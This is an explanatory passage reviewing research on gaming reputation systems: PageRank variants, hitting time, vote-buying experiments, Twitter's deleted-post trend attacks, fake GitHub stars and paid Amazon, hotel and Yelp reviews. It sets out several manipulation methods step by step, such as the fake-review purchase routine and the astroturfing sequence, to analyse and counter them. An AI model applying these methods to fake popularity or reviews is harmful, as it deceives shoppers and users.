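The proof does not apply to a rule that scores everyone relative to one node. If the scores start from Alice, copying the network creates a fake Alice, but no link leads from the real Alice to the copy, so the copied nodes score zero. One such rule, max-flow, treats each link as a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust it expresses. Bob's score is the largest amount that could flow from Alice to him. If the honest links to Bob have a total capacity of 5, his score cannot exceed 5, because anything that reaches him or his fakes has to come through those links.

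Max-flow meets both of Cheng and Friedman's definitions, but Stannat and colleagues pointed out a weakness. Each of Bob's fakes can also score 5, so 100 fakes have a combined score of 500. In a file-sharing network whose members help anyone with a good score, each fake could collect help separately. Stannat and colleagues therefore measure the ratio of the total score of all the attacker's identities to the score the attacker earned through real work, and consider a rule unsafe if fakes can raise that ratio without limit. This test is more useful than Cheng and Friedman's definitions where each identity can claim benefits separately.

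Max-flow also has a cost when everybody is honest. In earlier tests, it was worse than PageRank at separating trustworthy from untrustworthy participants.

### Ranking by hitting time

In *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* (2008), Hopcroft and Sheldon proposed a rule that removes the gain from loops. They define a page's reputation as the probability that the surfer, starting from a random jump, reaches the page before the next jump. The page's own links affect only what the surfer does after arriving, so its owner cannot raise its reputation by changing them.

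They also showed how this measure relates to PageRank. If q is the probability that a surfer who leaves a page jumps before returning to it, the page's PageRank is

p = (1 − c) · h/q

q is 1 for a page to which the surfer never returns by following links. If a page and one other link only to each other, the surfer is back in two steps unless a jump comes first, so q is 1 − c², or 0.28. Dividing by 0.28 multiplies the score by 3.6, the same multiplier as the link farm's. Ranking by h leaves out q, so the page gains nothing from the loop.

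An owner can still hurt other pages by removing links to them, but only to the extent that surfers were reaching them through the owner's page. Hopcroft and Sheldon proved that owners cannot use this tactic to overtake a page with at least twice their own reputation. With c at 0.85, an owner can catch up with at most 13 pages whose reputation is at least 1.5 times their own. The scores take longer to compute than PageRank, but the extra time grows only in proportion to the number of pages.

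Hitting time alone does not solve the problem of free pages. If the surfer can jump to any page, each extra page still receives some jumps and can send the surfer to the target. With 100 extra pages, an obscure page would have about 13 times the reputation of a typical one, compared with 46 times under PageRank. Hopcroft and Sheldon argued that on a graph as large as the web, an attacker would need many pages for a substantial effect, which is true for an attacker who wants to compete with famous sites. The gain from extra pages disappears if the surfer jumps only to vetted pages.

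Liu, Parkes and Seuken (2016), in *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils*, started every random walk from the person asking for the score. They worked out a cheater's best strategy under several scoring rules, assuming that no honest participant links to a fake one.

| Rule | What the cheat does about others | Best use of fakes |
|---|---|---|
| PageRank | Removes all links to them | As many as possible, each in a loop with the cheat |
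| PageRank from one person's viewpoint | Removes all links to them | One, in a loop with the cheat |
| Hitting time with jumps to any page | Removes all links to them | As many as possible, each linking to the cheat |
| Hitting time from one person's viewpoint | Removes all links to them | None |
| Average of reported scores | Gives them zero | As many as possible, each giving the cheat full marks |

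In simulations that included participants who created fakes, hitting time from one person's viewpoint also distinguished trustworthy from untrustworthy participants better than the other hitting-time rule and both forms of PageRank did. It suits a marketplace, where each buyer can start from people they have dealt with. A search engine that shows everybody the same ranking has no single viewpoint, so it would need to start from vetted pages instead.

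### The game between ranker and spammer

None of these rules stops a spammer from buying or hacking an existing page that already has honest links. Farach-Colton and colleagues included this possibility in a game between a ranker and a spammer. The spammer can create pages for free, change the links on any page they own, and acquire other people's pages, except vetted ones, at a cost. The ranker chooses the scoring rule and can make particular pages more expensive to acquire, for example by having staff watch them.

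The costs of all unvetted pages add up to 1, and so do the scores. A rule's spam resistance is the highest ratio of cost to score that the ranker can force on the spammer. Ordinary PageRank has a resistance of zero because link farms cost nothing. A rule that gives score only to vetted pages has unlimited resistance, but it cannot rank the rest.

PageRank with jumps to a single vetted page falls in between. If the ranker sets each page's cost in proportion to its score, the resistance is at least the probability of a jump, usually 0.15. A spammer who spends 1 percent of the total cost can then get at most 6.7 percent of the total score. The surfer arrives at the acquired pages no more often than before, but the spammer can keep the surfer on their own pages until the next jump, which comes after 6.7 steps on average.

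The second measure, distortion, is the largest factor by which a page's score differs from its score under a random walk without jumps, ignoring differences between negligible scores. Jumping only to a single vetted page produces high distortion. If a million pages all link to one another, each would score a millionth without jumps, but the vetted page gets at least 15 percent, which is 150,000 times as much. Ordinary PageRank can also have high distortion, because someone can inflate a page's score by replacing one link to it with thousands of two-step paths through new pages.

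Farach-Colton and colleagues found that every well-studied rule did badly on spam resistance, distortion or both. They analysed Min-PPR, a version that they report Google used. Min-PPR computes a separate ranking starting from each of several vetted pages, gives every page its lowest score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This removes the spikes in score near vetted pages, because a page near one vetted page gets no extra score in the rankings that start from the others. With k vetted pages and a jump probability of ε, the rule has a spam resistance of at least ε/(3k). Its distortion is close to 1, the ideal value, on networks that mix fast enough.

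The guarantee is weak for a network as large as the web. With 10 billion pages, the distortion theorem applies only if the surfer jumps at most once in about 7,000 steps, instead of once in seven. At that rate, with 20 vetted pages, the guaranteed resistance is about 0.0000024, so the proof doesn't rule out a spammer getting 42 percent of the score for a millionth of the total cost. The proofs cover the worst case, so the rule may do much better in practice. They show that a rule can combine low distortion with some resistance to spam, but not that the combination is strong enough at the scale of the web.

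The game also implies that the ranker should watch high-scoring pages most closely for spam, because a spammer gains most by acquiring them.

### What Google prohibits

Google's spam policies for web search, as they stood in 2025, cover acquired pages as well as link farms. Google treats links as spam if they were created mainly to manipulate rankings, including links bought for that purpose, excessive link exchanges and links created by automated programs. Companies may still pay for links as advertising if they mark them as sponsored in the page's code.

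Since March 2024 the policies have also prohibited two ways of exploiting a site's existing reputation. One is buying an expired domain name and filling it with low-value pages so that they benefit from the old site's standing. The other is publishing a third party's pages on an established site mainly because that site ranks well.

Google introduced a rule on "scaled content abuse" at the same time. It prohibits generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings rather than to help users. The rule applies whether people or generative AI wrote the pages, so Google does not have to establish how they were produced.

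Sites that break these rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google also tries to cancel the effect of spam links, and warns site owners that they cannot regain any ranking benefit those links brought.

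## Bought votes and their effect on later votes

Visitors can see votes, likes, stars and download counts, though they usually can't see the links that raise a page's rank, so a false vote can attract genuine ones. If someone buys five upvotes for a forum post, the next reader may find the post nearer the top of the page, or may think better of it because other people seem to like it. If that reader also votes for it, the new vote can influence later readers in the same way.

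These effects work through two channels, visibility and social influence. Many sites sort by votes, so a higher count brings more readers, some of whom vote. Reddit's r/popular page, for example, ranks posts by a "hot" score that probably combines age, votes and rate of comments, according to *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025). Social influence changes what readers think of the post, and needs only a displayed count. A site could remove most of the social influence by hiding its counts, or most of the gain in visibility by sorting posts by time, but either change alone would leave the other effect in place.

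### A random first vote on a news site

Popular posts may simply be good, so watching votes accumulate can't show whether early votes cause later ones. To test this, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, followed 101,281 comments over five months on a Reddit-like news site they could not name. As soon as a comment appeared, they randomly gave it a false upvote, a false downvote or no vote. The Brazilian site Observatório da Imprensa reports that 4,049 comments got the upvote and 1,942 the downvote.

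A false upvote on a comment made the next viewer 32 percent more likely to upvote it and raised its final rating by 25 percent on average, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. The effect appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or the "fun" category. False downvotes brought more genuine downvotes, but also more upvotes from readers who seemed to be correcting them. The net effect was slightly positive and not statistically significant.

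Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, point out that this site listed comments by recency. A false vote couldn't move a comment up the page, so the gain must have come from readers' reactions to the count. The count might have drawn more people into voting or changed how people judged the comment. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the researchers could separate these possibilities because they observed the same users many times. The false votes led to more voting, but they also raised the proportion of upvotes within groups of users, so changed opinions explain at least part of the effect.

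### Random votes on Reddit

Between September 2013 and January 2014, Glenski and Weninger ran a program that picked the newest post on Reddit every two minutes and gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing, with equal probability. The program cast some votes at once and others up to an hour later. After four days the researchers recorded each post's score and subtracted their own vote. Across 93,019 posts, the program's upvotes raised the average final score by 11 percent and its downvotes lowered it by 5 percent.

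A few very successful posts account for much of these averages. At least half of all posts ended with a score of 2 or less. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015), an earlier report on the same posts, found that an upvote left the median score unchanged, while a downvote lowered it from 2 to 1. Upvoted posts were 24.6 percent more likely than untouched ones to reach a score of 2,000. One bought upvote therefore does nothing for most posts, but slightly improves the chance of a rare success. Downvotes did not reduce the chance of a very high score, probably because a post that attracts thousands of votes soon makes up for a single downvote.

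The results for comments were almost the reverse of those on the news site. In a second experiment with 96,486 Reddit comments, a false downvote cut the average final score by 37 percent, while a false upvote made no significant difference.

Differences in visibility could explain why readers corrected false downvotes on the news site but not on Reddit. Reddit orders comments by votes and by default shows only the top 200, so in a long thread one downvote may hide a comment from the people who would have corrected it. On the news site, downvoted comments stayed in place. The news site also let users befriend one another, and the sociologist Duncan Watts suggested that friends did much of the correcting.

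In the Reddit comment experiment, an equal chance of each treatment should have produced three groups of about 32,200 comments, but 35,704 were upvoted, 31,830 downvoted and 28,952 left untouched. Chance almost never produces differences that large, so something else affected which comments went into which group, and it may also have affected the scores. The groups of posts were nearly equal, so the 5 percent fall for posts is more reliable. An effect that small could easily have gone unnoticed on the news site, where only 1,942 comments received a false downvote.

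Researchers from the consulting firm Thinkst tested a more realistic attack with groups of fake Reddit accounts, according to Vice's *Researchers apologize for gaming Reddit with fake accounts*. They easily put posts on the front page of r/netsec, a computer-security forum with more than 130,000 subscribers. On r/worldnews, with more than six million, they had less success promoting posts but could still push them down, in one case from 70 points to 30. They advised attackers to downvote a post as early as possible, because it gets few genuine upvotes once its score falls below the threshold for display. Moderators of r/netsec identified 20 of the researchers' 50 accounts.

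### Position compared with displayed counts

In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) varied the position of posts and their vote and comment counts separately. They showed 585 American Reddit users three screenshots of r/popular, each with ten posts, and asked them to choose one to three posts they would like to read. Different people saw the same posts in different positions, and some saw no counts.

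Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place lowered the odds that a participant would choose it by about 40 percent. A post with a one-in-four chance at the top would have about a one-in-six chance lower down. Few participants said that position had influenced them. Neither the size of the counts nor whether they were displayed had a significant effect.

This is consistent with the news-site experiment. Every post on r/popular has already attracted many votes, so participants could learn little from the counts about which posts were better, whereas a new comment with one upvote looks different from one with none. Participants also chose what to read and did not vote. The two experiments suggest that a bought vote on a new comment works partly by influencing readers' opinions, while one on a ranked feed helps mainly by moving the post higher.

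False votes also affect the people who receive them. Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026), in *Good Question!*, gave one or two anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen new questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Among 22,856 users, 28.8 percent of those who received upvotes asked another question within four weeks, compared with 27.1 percent of the others. The upvotes also raised the share who answered somebody else's question from 16.3 to 18.4 percent. They made questions more visible and so more likely to get answers, which accounted for a substantial part of the increase in answering but little of the increase in asking. A second upvote had no additional effect on asking or answering.

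### How long a false lead lasts

For *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website in the mid-2000s where 14,341 people could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw no download counts, and the rest were divided among eight separate "worlds", each with its own counts. Stronger social influence made success more unequal and less predictable, although the best songs rarely did badly.

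Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the data and found that counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Falsely inflating a song's count in this market therefore brings it more listeners, who still judge it for themselves.

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested the effect of false download counts. After a start-up period, they inverted the ranking in two worlds by swapping the positions and counts of the most and least popular songs, the second most and second least popular, and so on. The false counts reduced total downloads and weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity.

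The better songs nevertheless began to recover. van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, examined the 20 pairs in which the swap had favoured the song that was less popular among people who saw no counts. The worse song's advantage shrank in all 20. Among the second half of participants, the best song got 99 downloads to the worst song's 58 in one world, but only 75 to 74 in the other, so even the best song had not fully recovered there when the experiment ended.

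Van de Rijt argued that a false leader stays ahead only if newcomers choose it at least as often as earlier people appear to have chosen it. Suppose 15 percent of people would naturally prefer option A, but the display shows that 95 percent have chosen it. If newcomers settle halfway between their own taste and the crowd's, 55 percent choose A. Once there have been as many newcomers as earlier choosers, the display shows 75 percent. The next group therefore feels less pressure to choose A, and its share keeps falling.

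One experiment used seven choices between pairs of pictures, songs or texts, and gave the less preferred option in each pair a false vote share of about 93 percent. Thousands of participants then chose. The first hundred picked the false leader about half the time, but the preferred option eventually won all seven contests. Over the whole experiment, the false leaders got between 34 and 43 percent of participants' choices, compared with 31 to 41 percent among people who saw no counts.

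Social influence alone therefore seems too weak to keep a clearly worse item on top. But recovery took hundreds of choices, and at least half of Reddit posts never get more than a couple of votes. A false lead can also benefit the manipulator before it fades, for example if a product needs to look popular only during its launch.

The first few false signals seem to matter most. Van de Rijt also reviewed an earlier experiment in which he and colleagues donated to projects without backers on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Projects given four donations attracted about eight times as many later donations as projects given none. They attracted only about twice as many as projects given one, and that difference was not statistically significant. The researchers' donations did not measurably increase the number of projects that reached their funding goal.

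False leads proved more durable when popularity also controlled what people could choose. In another version of van de Rijt's experiment, each newcomer saw only the options that two randomly drawn predecessors had chosen. If both had chosen A, the software recorded A without asking. Let p be A's share so far and q the probability that someone offered both options takes A. The probability that the newcomer ends up with A is

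p² + 2p(1 − p)q

This is greater than p whenever q is above one half, so A's share then keeps growing towards 100 percent. In five of the seven contests, q stayed below one half. In the other two it was 54 and 55 percent, and the false leader locked in. With 550 participants, the 54 percent could be a chance result, so the evidence for lock-in is weaker in that contest than in the one with 55 percent.

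### Lists of the most popular items

News sites often display their most-read articles, so a few false reads can bring many real ones to an article just below the cutoff. Suppose that the tenth article has 1,000 reads, the eleventh has 990, and a place on the list brings 300 reads an hour. Someone who adds 11 false reads to the eleventh article puts it on the list. Ignoring readers who arrive by other routes, it has 1,301 reads an hour later, while the article it displaced still has 1,000. If the site then removes the false reads, the promoted article still has 1,290 and keeps its place.

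Prawesh and Padmanabhan (2014), in *The “Most Popular News” Recommender*, proposed probabilistic selection to counter this amplification. The site picks articles at random, favouring those with more reads, instead of always listing those with the highest counts. If the two articles in the example compete for one place and their chances are proportional to their reads, the 11 false reads raise the eleventh article's chance from 49.7 to 50.0 percent. This adds less than one read an hour on average, compared with 300 under the fixed list.

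The lottery removes the reward for just crossing the threshold, but it still rewards false reads in proportion to their number. If the two articles are equally appealing and new reads go to whichever one the lottery shows, each article's expected share of the reads stays at the level the attacker set. Van de Rijt's last experiment also tied exposure to popularity in this way, and a false lead of 93 percent could persist. The site also has to accept that the lottery will sometimes list a less popular article in place of a more popular one.

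### Trends made from deleted posts

Twitter's lists of trending topics had a flaw that made false popularity especially cheap. The software recalculated trends every five minutes from recent posts, but did not check whether those posts still existed. Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2019), in *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, describe how attackers exploited this:

1. Many accounts under one party's control post the chosen keyword at almost the same time, surrounded by enough other words to get past the spam filter.
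2. Within minutes, the accounts delete the posts, usually all together.
3. The keyword reaches the trends list, where real users see it and may start posting about it.

Deleting the posts hid the evidence from Twitter, researchers and users who might have reported spam. It also let attackers use hijacked accounts without their owners noticing. Elmas and colleagues confirmed this by signing up a test account for a scheme that promised free followers and stole login details. The attackers used it to post 563 times in six months and deleted the posts soon afterwards. Because deletion left a new trend with no posts, the attackers could also post under it first and so appear first when people clicked on it.

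Elmas and colleagues found more than 19,000 keywords that had trended in this way since 2015, with the help of at least 108,000 accounts. These attacks produced at least 47 percent of the top five daily trends in Turkey, and at least 20 percent of the top ten global trends in the period studied. These shares are a better measure of the attackers' success at creating trends than of their influence, because some fake trends never attracted real users. An advertisement for a café drew posts only from the attackers' accounts. A slogan for a candidate in the 2019 Istanbul election spread to popular users and then to a wider public, and a slogan telling Syrians to leave Turkey caused a real controversy. The attacks made all three trend, but whether people joined in depended on the topic.

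The researchers reported the problem to Twitter in July 2019 and again in June 2020. Twitter acknowledged the attacks, but they were still going on in February 2021.

### Bought stars on GitHub

GitHub, the main site for sharing open-source software, lets users star a project they like or want to find again. Programmers use the number of stars to decide which software to trust, and some investors use it to judge start-ups. Sellers offer stars in batches, usually of 50 or 100. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched records from July 2019 to December 2024 and identified 6.0 million suspected fake stars in campaigns for 18,617 projects, with a surge in 2024.

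He and colleagues compared each project's monthly fake and real stars to see whether fake stars led to real ones. Doubling the number of fake stars in a month was associated with about 5 percent more real stars the next month and 2 percent more the month after. Doubling real stars was associated with about 29 percent more real stars the next month. Beyond two months, projects with more fake stars gained fewer real ones. This was not a randomised experiment, and they acknowledge that an inexperienced developer might both buy stars and build software that people don't want. The short-lived gain fits van de Rijt's finding that false leads fade.

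Most of these projects were probably not trying to attract real stars. The names of the deleted ones suggest that many posed as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools to spread malware. One had 111 stars, at least 109 of them apparently fake, and contained code that stole cryptocurrency. In such cases the attacker needs the star count only to mislead visitors who are about to download the program, and a recovery in the ranking months later does not help the victims.

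By early 2025, about 90 percent of the projects with fake-star campaigns had disappeared from GitHub, roughly 16 times the rate for randomly chosen projects. GitHub probably removed many of them, though owners can also delete their own. He and colleagues estimated that about 30 percent of the remaining projects were spam or malware. They also found malicious projects whose stars GitHub had all removed while leaving the programs available. They suggested that GitHub may treat fake accounts and malware as separate problems, even though a burst of fake stars could help it find malware.

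### Accounts run by AI

Automated accounts are a problem when they pose as unconnected people, but automation alone does not make an account manipulative. Reddit's users encourage developers to put the word "bot" in the names of automated accounts, and *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) describes relations between users and bots there as fairly good.

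The accounts behind Turkey's fake trends were easy to recognise from their posts, which were strings of unrelated words such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel". At the time, Elmas and colleagues thought that text generators would be expensive to use and could not yet write short, relevant posts about a brand-new keyword. Current language models do this cheaply, so nonsense text is no longer a reliable way to spot fake accounts. Researchers have already observed AI-written conversation in coordinated networks, such as the one on X that the Cambridge researchers cited.

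Predictions that such networks will come to control votes and trends go further than these observations. A vote or a star contains no text, so a language model doesn't make the signal more convincing. It can give each account a believable history, which helps on sites that discount votes from new or inactive accounts. But however realistic the accounts look, a seller who promises quick delivery must either use new throwaway accounts or have the same accounts act on the same items within a short time, as He and colleagues point out. Buyers who can wait for their votes would leave a fainter pattern.

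## Fake reviews

A review combines a star rating, which the site counts, with text that shoppers read. Someone who fakes one has to write text that sounds like a customer's and, on some sites, buy the product. Many sellers pay other people to do both, and economists have described which sellers do this, what they pay and some of the effects.

### How sellers buy reviews

For several years Amazon sellers have recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. For *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) sent research assistants into these groups, which anyone could find by searching Facebook for "Amazon Review". On a typical day in 2020 there were about 23 groups, each with an average of 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews a day. Facebook deleted groups from time to time, but others soon replaced them.

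A typical deal had three steps:

1. The seller posted a photo of the product and privately sent interested members some search words. Sellers avoided sending a link because Amazon might notice it.
2. The reviewer found the product through Amazon's search, paid for it, waited about ten days and posted a five-star review, preferably a long one with photos.
3. The seller refunded the price through PayPal, usually with the sales tax and PayPal's fee. For about 15 percent of products the seller also offered a commission, which averaged $6.24.

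Amazon marked the review as a "Verified Purchase" because the reviewer had bought the product. Sellers accepted only people in the United States who had an Amazon account and had posted reviews before, so no one had to invent a review history for these accounts. But the refund depended on a five-star rating, and many reviewers never used the product or even opened the box. He et al. distinguish this from incentivised reviews, in which a customer gets a free or cheaper product whatever rating they give and usually discloses the incentive. Amazon itself has run such programmes.

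Fake reviews cost less on sites that don't require a purchase. The Singapore broadcaster CNA's investigation *Sold for S$5 per post* (2026) found six businesses, including a law firm, a funeral home and a private investigator, that had ordered fake reviews from two suppliers. *Inside Singapore's fake review trade* (Rahman, 2026) found reviews listed at S$1 to S$2 each, and reported that the country's competition watchdog had also found restaurants, doctors and tuition agencies among the buyers. Many of these businesses sell services that people rarely buy, so new customers have little experience of their own to check the reviews against.

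Review brokers advertise openly enough for outsiders to test them. Which?, a British consumer organisation, signed up with them, listed a fake business on Google and bought reviews for it. Google had told Which? that its software scans every review before publication, but the fake reviews still appeared. The bought reviews arrived more slowly on Trustpilot, a large review site.

### When a bought review pays

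He and colleagues also worked out how many extra sales a fake review must bring to pay for itself. Let P be the product's price and λ the share of the price left after production costs. Amazon takes a commission c, sales tax is τ and PayPal's fee is f, all as shares of the price. The seller refunds P(1 + τ + f), gets P(1 − c) back from Amazon, and has given away an item that cost P(1 − λ) to make. The review therefore costs

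P(1 − λ + τ + f + c)

Every additional sale to a real customer earns P(λ − c). Dividing the cost by this gives the number of sales needed to break even:

Q = (1 − λ + τ + f + c)/(λ − c)

The price cancels out, so the number of extra sales a seller needs to recover the cost of a fake review depends on the profit margin. With a tax of 6.56 percent, a PayPal fee of 2.9 percent and a commission of 8 percent, a seller whose $25 product costs $15 to make spends $19.40 on a fake review and earns $8 on each extra sale, so the seller needs 2.4 sales to break even. If the product costs $20 to make, the review costs $24.40, each extra sale earns $3, and the seller needs 8.1 sales. A seller whose product costs about 37 percent of its price to make needs one. Sellers with cheaply made products therefore have more reason to buy reviews than rivals who charge the same and spend more on quality.

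For the first of these two products, the seller who needed 32 five-star ratings to raise an average from 3.2 to 4 would pay about $620 for them, while verifying the accounts would cost less than $4. On a site that accepts reviews without a purchase, the same 32 ratings would cost 160 Singapore dollars at the price CNA found.

The formula leaves out punishment, as He and colleagues acknowledge. A fuller version subtracts rL from the profit, where r is the chance of getting caught and L is the total resulting loss, including fines, a closed account and lost customer trust. Suppose the seller of the first product buys 100 reviews and each brings five extra sales. The campaign earns about $2,060. If one such seller in 20 gets caught, L must be more than about $41,000 for the campaign to lose money on average.

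L varies a lot between sellers. A famous brand can lose customers for all its products, while a small seller that can open a new shop under another name loses little, as Friedman and Resnick's work on cheap pseudonyms would predict. Almost none of the sellers in the Facebook groups were well-known brands, although brands could be using more private channels.

Rivals seldom attack each other this way on Amazon for the same reason. A seller who wants to place a one-star review on a competitor's product has to buy it at full price, and any customers the review drives away may go to a third seller. On a site where reviewers don't have to buy anything, a fake negative review of a competitor costs no more than a fake positive review of one's own business.

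Some economists have argued that fake reviews may do little harm, or even help shoppers. In a 2006 model by Chrysanthos Dellarocas, good sellers buy more fake reviews than bad ones if each further rise in rating adds more sales than the one before. The fakes would then exaggerate real differences in quality instead of hiding them. New sellers with good products might also use them to get started, since few shoppers choose a product without reviews. The margin formula suggests instead that low-quality sellers buy more, so only data from real markets can settle who buys the most.

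Platforms also have mixed motives. If a fake review leads to a sale, the platform earns its commission, but shoppers who feel cheated may stop believing the ratings.

### Hotels on two sites

In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) looked for evidence of fake hotel reviews without trying to identify individual fakes. They used the fact that only paying customers could review a hotel on Expedia, a booking site, while anyone could post on TripAdvisor, which made faking a review much cheaper there.

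The researchers compared the gap between the two sites across different kinds of hotel, because a gap alone could arise if people who post on TripAdvisor are more generous or harsher than Expedia's customers. They argued that an independent hotel whose owner has no other hotels gains most from faking reviews, and a branded chain hotel whose owner has several gains least.

In an invented example, 40 percent of an independent hotel's reviews have five stars on TripAdvisor and 34 percent on Expedia, while a chain hotel's shares are 38 and 36 percent. The gap is six percentage points for the independent hotel and two for the chain. If TripAdvisor's reviewers were just more generous, both hotels should have roughly the same gap, so the extra four points suggest that the independent hotel is promoting itself.

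Mayzlin and colleagues found this pattern in the real data. Hotels with a strong incentive to fake reviews had a greater share of five-star reviews on TripAdvisor than on Expedia, and hotels whose neighbours had a strong incentive to fake had more one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor. The result for neighbours is more convincing. Guests of independent hotels might differ between the sites in ways that guests of chains do not, but it is hard to see why the ownership of the hotel next door would make honest guests harsher on TripAdvisor.

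The method measures how much more some hotels fake reviews than others, so it can't estimate the total amount of faking. If chains also fake reviews on TripAdvisor, the comparison cancels out the amount common to both groups. The method also needs a site where faking is difficult, and the trade in fake reviews on Facebook shows that limiting reviews to buyers doesn't guarantee this. He et al. point out that the comparison would fail on Amazon, where the fake reviews come from verified purchases.

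### Restaurant reviews that Yelp filtered

Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, used a platform's judgement instead. Yelp, an American site where people review local businesses, uses software to filter out suspicious reviews. Luca and Zervas used these filtered reviews as a proxy for fraud, gave evidence for that assumption, and examined which restaurants had the most.

Filtered reviews were more common for restaurants with low ratings, independent restaurants and those with more close competitors. Alabama Public Radio (2013), which covered the study before its publication, reported that restaurants with few or poor reviews were more likely to praise themselves, and that chains, which benefit less from Yelp, were less likely to cheat. These results agree with the hotel study on who has the strongest motive, although the two studies used different evidence.

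About 16 percent of the restaurant reviews in *Fake It Till You Make It* had been filtered, but the share of fakes could be lower or higher, because a filter can miss fakes and remove genuine reviews. If 10 percent of all reviews are fake, and the filter removes 70 percent of the fakes and 10 percent of the genuine reviews, it removes 7 + 9 = 16 percent of all reviews, and more than half of those are genuine. If 20 percent are fake, and the filter removes 70 percent of them and 2.5 percent of the genuine reviews, it removes 14 + 2 = 16 percent.

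The filter's mistakes matter less for comparisons between restaurants if they are equally common at every restaurant. They may not be, because a restaurant with few reviews may attract more first-time reviewers, whose honest reviews the filter could flag as suspicious. Such mistakes could explain some of the link between a weak reputation and suspicious reviews.

### Amazon products before and after a campaign

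In the Amazon study, published in *Marketing Science* in 2022, the researchers could identify sellers who buy reviews because they saw them asking for reviews in the Facebook groups. Between October 2019 and June 2020 they found about 1,500 products in these groups and tracked their ratings, reviews, prices and sales ranks on Amazon. They also tracked reviews for 2,714 competing products.

Sellers did not buy fake reviews mainly for new or unpopular products. The products averaged 4.4 stars when their sellers were first seen recruiting reviewers, against 4.2 for competing products, and recruiting began within a week of launch for only 17 of them. Earlier campaigns may have raised some of those ratings. Even a well-rated product can gain from a few more reviews, since the typical one had 45 and, with an average of 4.4, would need only nine more five-star reviews to reach 4.5.

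In the first two weeks after a seller's first request for fake reviews on Facebook, the product's weekly average rating rose by about 0.11 stars and its weekly number of reviews by more than half. Sales rose from roughly 16 to 20 units a week, and the product moved about a third of the way towards the top of Amazon's search results. The rise in ratings disappeared within two to four weeks. Sales also fell back when the campaign ended, but the better search position lasted at least two more months.

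These changes alone don't prove that the reviews caused the sales, because sellers tended to start buying reviews when sales were falling, and many cut prices and bought advertising at the same time. To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used a purge in mid-March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. They identified 74 products whose sellers had begun recruiting reviewers shortly before or during the purge, and so had tried to buy reviews but got little from them. They compared these products with 1,307 whose sellers had recruited at other times.

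A lower sales rank is better, and the best seller ranks 1. After products began recruiting, the rank number rose by about 22 percent for those whose campaigns the purge caught and fell by about 16 percent for the others. A product ranked 20,000th would have dropped to about 24,400th if caught and climbed to about 16,800th if not. The second number is 31 percent lower than the first. He and colleagues report the same gap as 45.5 percent, measured from the lower number.

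The comparison depends on the two groups being alike. The 74 products were older and had more reviews, so the researchers matched them statistically with similar products from the other group. The purge seems to have targeted particular reviewers rather than particular products. As a check, the researchers reran the analysis as if the purge had happened four weeks earlier or later, and the difference between the groups disappeared. However, the real purge coincided with the first weeks of the pandemic lockdowns in the United States. The method accounts for changes in demand that affected every product equally, but a surge in demand for one kind of product could still distort the results for a group of only 74.

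The study's evidence suggests that sellers of good products do not buy most of the fake reviews. After the campaigns stopped, the share of one-star reviews rose considerably. Among products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when their sellers began recruiting reviewers, it passed 20 percent within two months. New sellers with good products would have kept their high ratings. In the 2021 paper, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio concluded that the practice deceives and harms consumers. In the abstract of the published version (2022), they state only that sellers use it mostly for low-quality products. That claim is safer because some buyers may leave one star to correct a rating they consider inflated, even if the product is not bad.

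Amazon found many of the fakes and eventually deleted about 43 percent of the reviews on these products, mostly five-star reviews with more photos and longer texts than the rest. But half of the deletions took longer than 53 days, while half of the campaigns lasted six days or less, so many sellers had already made their extra sales by the time Amazon acted.

### How many reviews are fake

None of these studies gives the share of all reviews that are fake. The Amazon study covers only sellers who advertised in Facebook groups, so it shows what bought reviews do for such products but not how many other sellers cheat. In an article carried by the American Association for Physician Leadership, its researchers wrote that as many as 4.5 million sellers had sourced reviews through these groups in a year. That figure looks more like a count of posts than of sellers, since 23 groups with 568 requests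 a day each would produce 4.8 million requests a year. The researchers also warn in their paper that its totals probably count the same people several times, because sellers post in more than one group.

Platforms publish how many reviews they remove. Trustpilot (2026) reports that it removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025. According to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026), that was 11 percent of the 70 million reviews the company received. Trustpilot's chief executive gave the company's 2023 figure in Fortune (2024). Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports totals for Google and Amazon that the bank Capital One collected.

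| Platform | Year | Reviews removed or blocked | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot | 2023 | 3.3 million | Fake reviews |
| Trustpilot | 2024 | 4.5 million | About 7 percent of reviews |
| Trustpilot | 2025 | 7.8 million | 11 percent of reviews received |
| Google | 2024 | 240 million | Reviews that broke any of its policies, including fakes |
| Amazon | 2024 | More than 275 million | Fake reviews |

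The numbers depend on both how many fakes there are and how much effort goes into finding them. Amazon spent more than $500 million in a year on the problem. Google's total includes rule-breaking of every kind. For scale, people posted over a billion reviews on Google Maps in 2025 (Samantaray, 2026, *New ways we’re protecting businesses on Maps*).

A platform can count only the fake reviews it catches, so its total doesn't show how many remain. If Trustpilot's checks caught 90 percent of the fakes in 2025, people submitted about 8.7 million and 0.9 million got through, making up 1.4 percent of the 62 million published reviews. If the checks caught half, 7.8 million got through, and one published review in eight was fake. These estimates would be lower if Trustpilot removed some genuine reviews by mistake.

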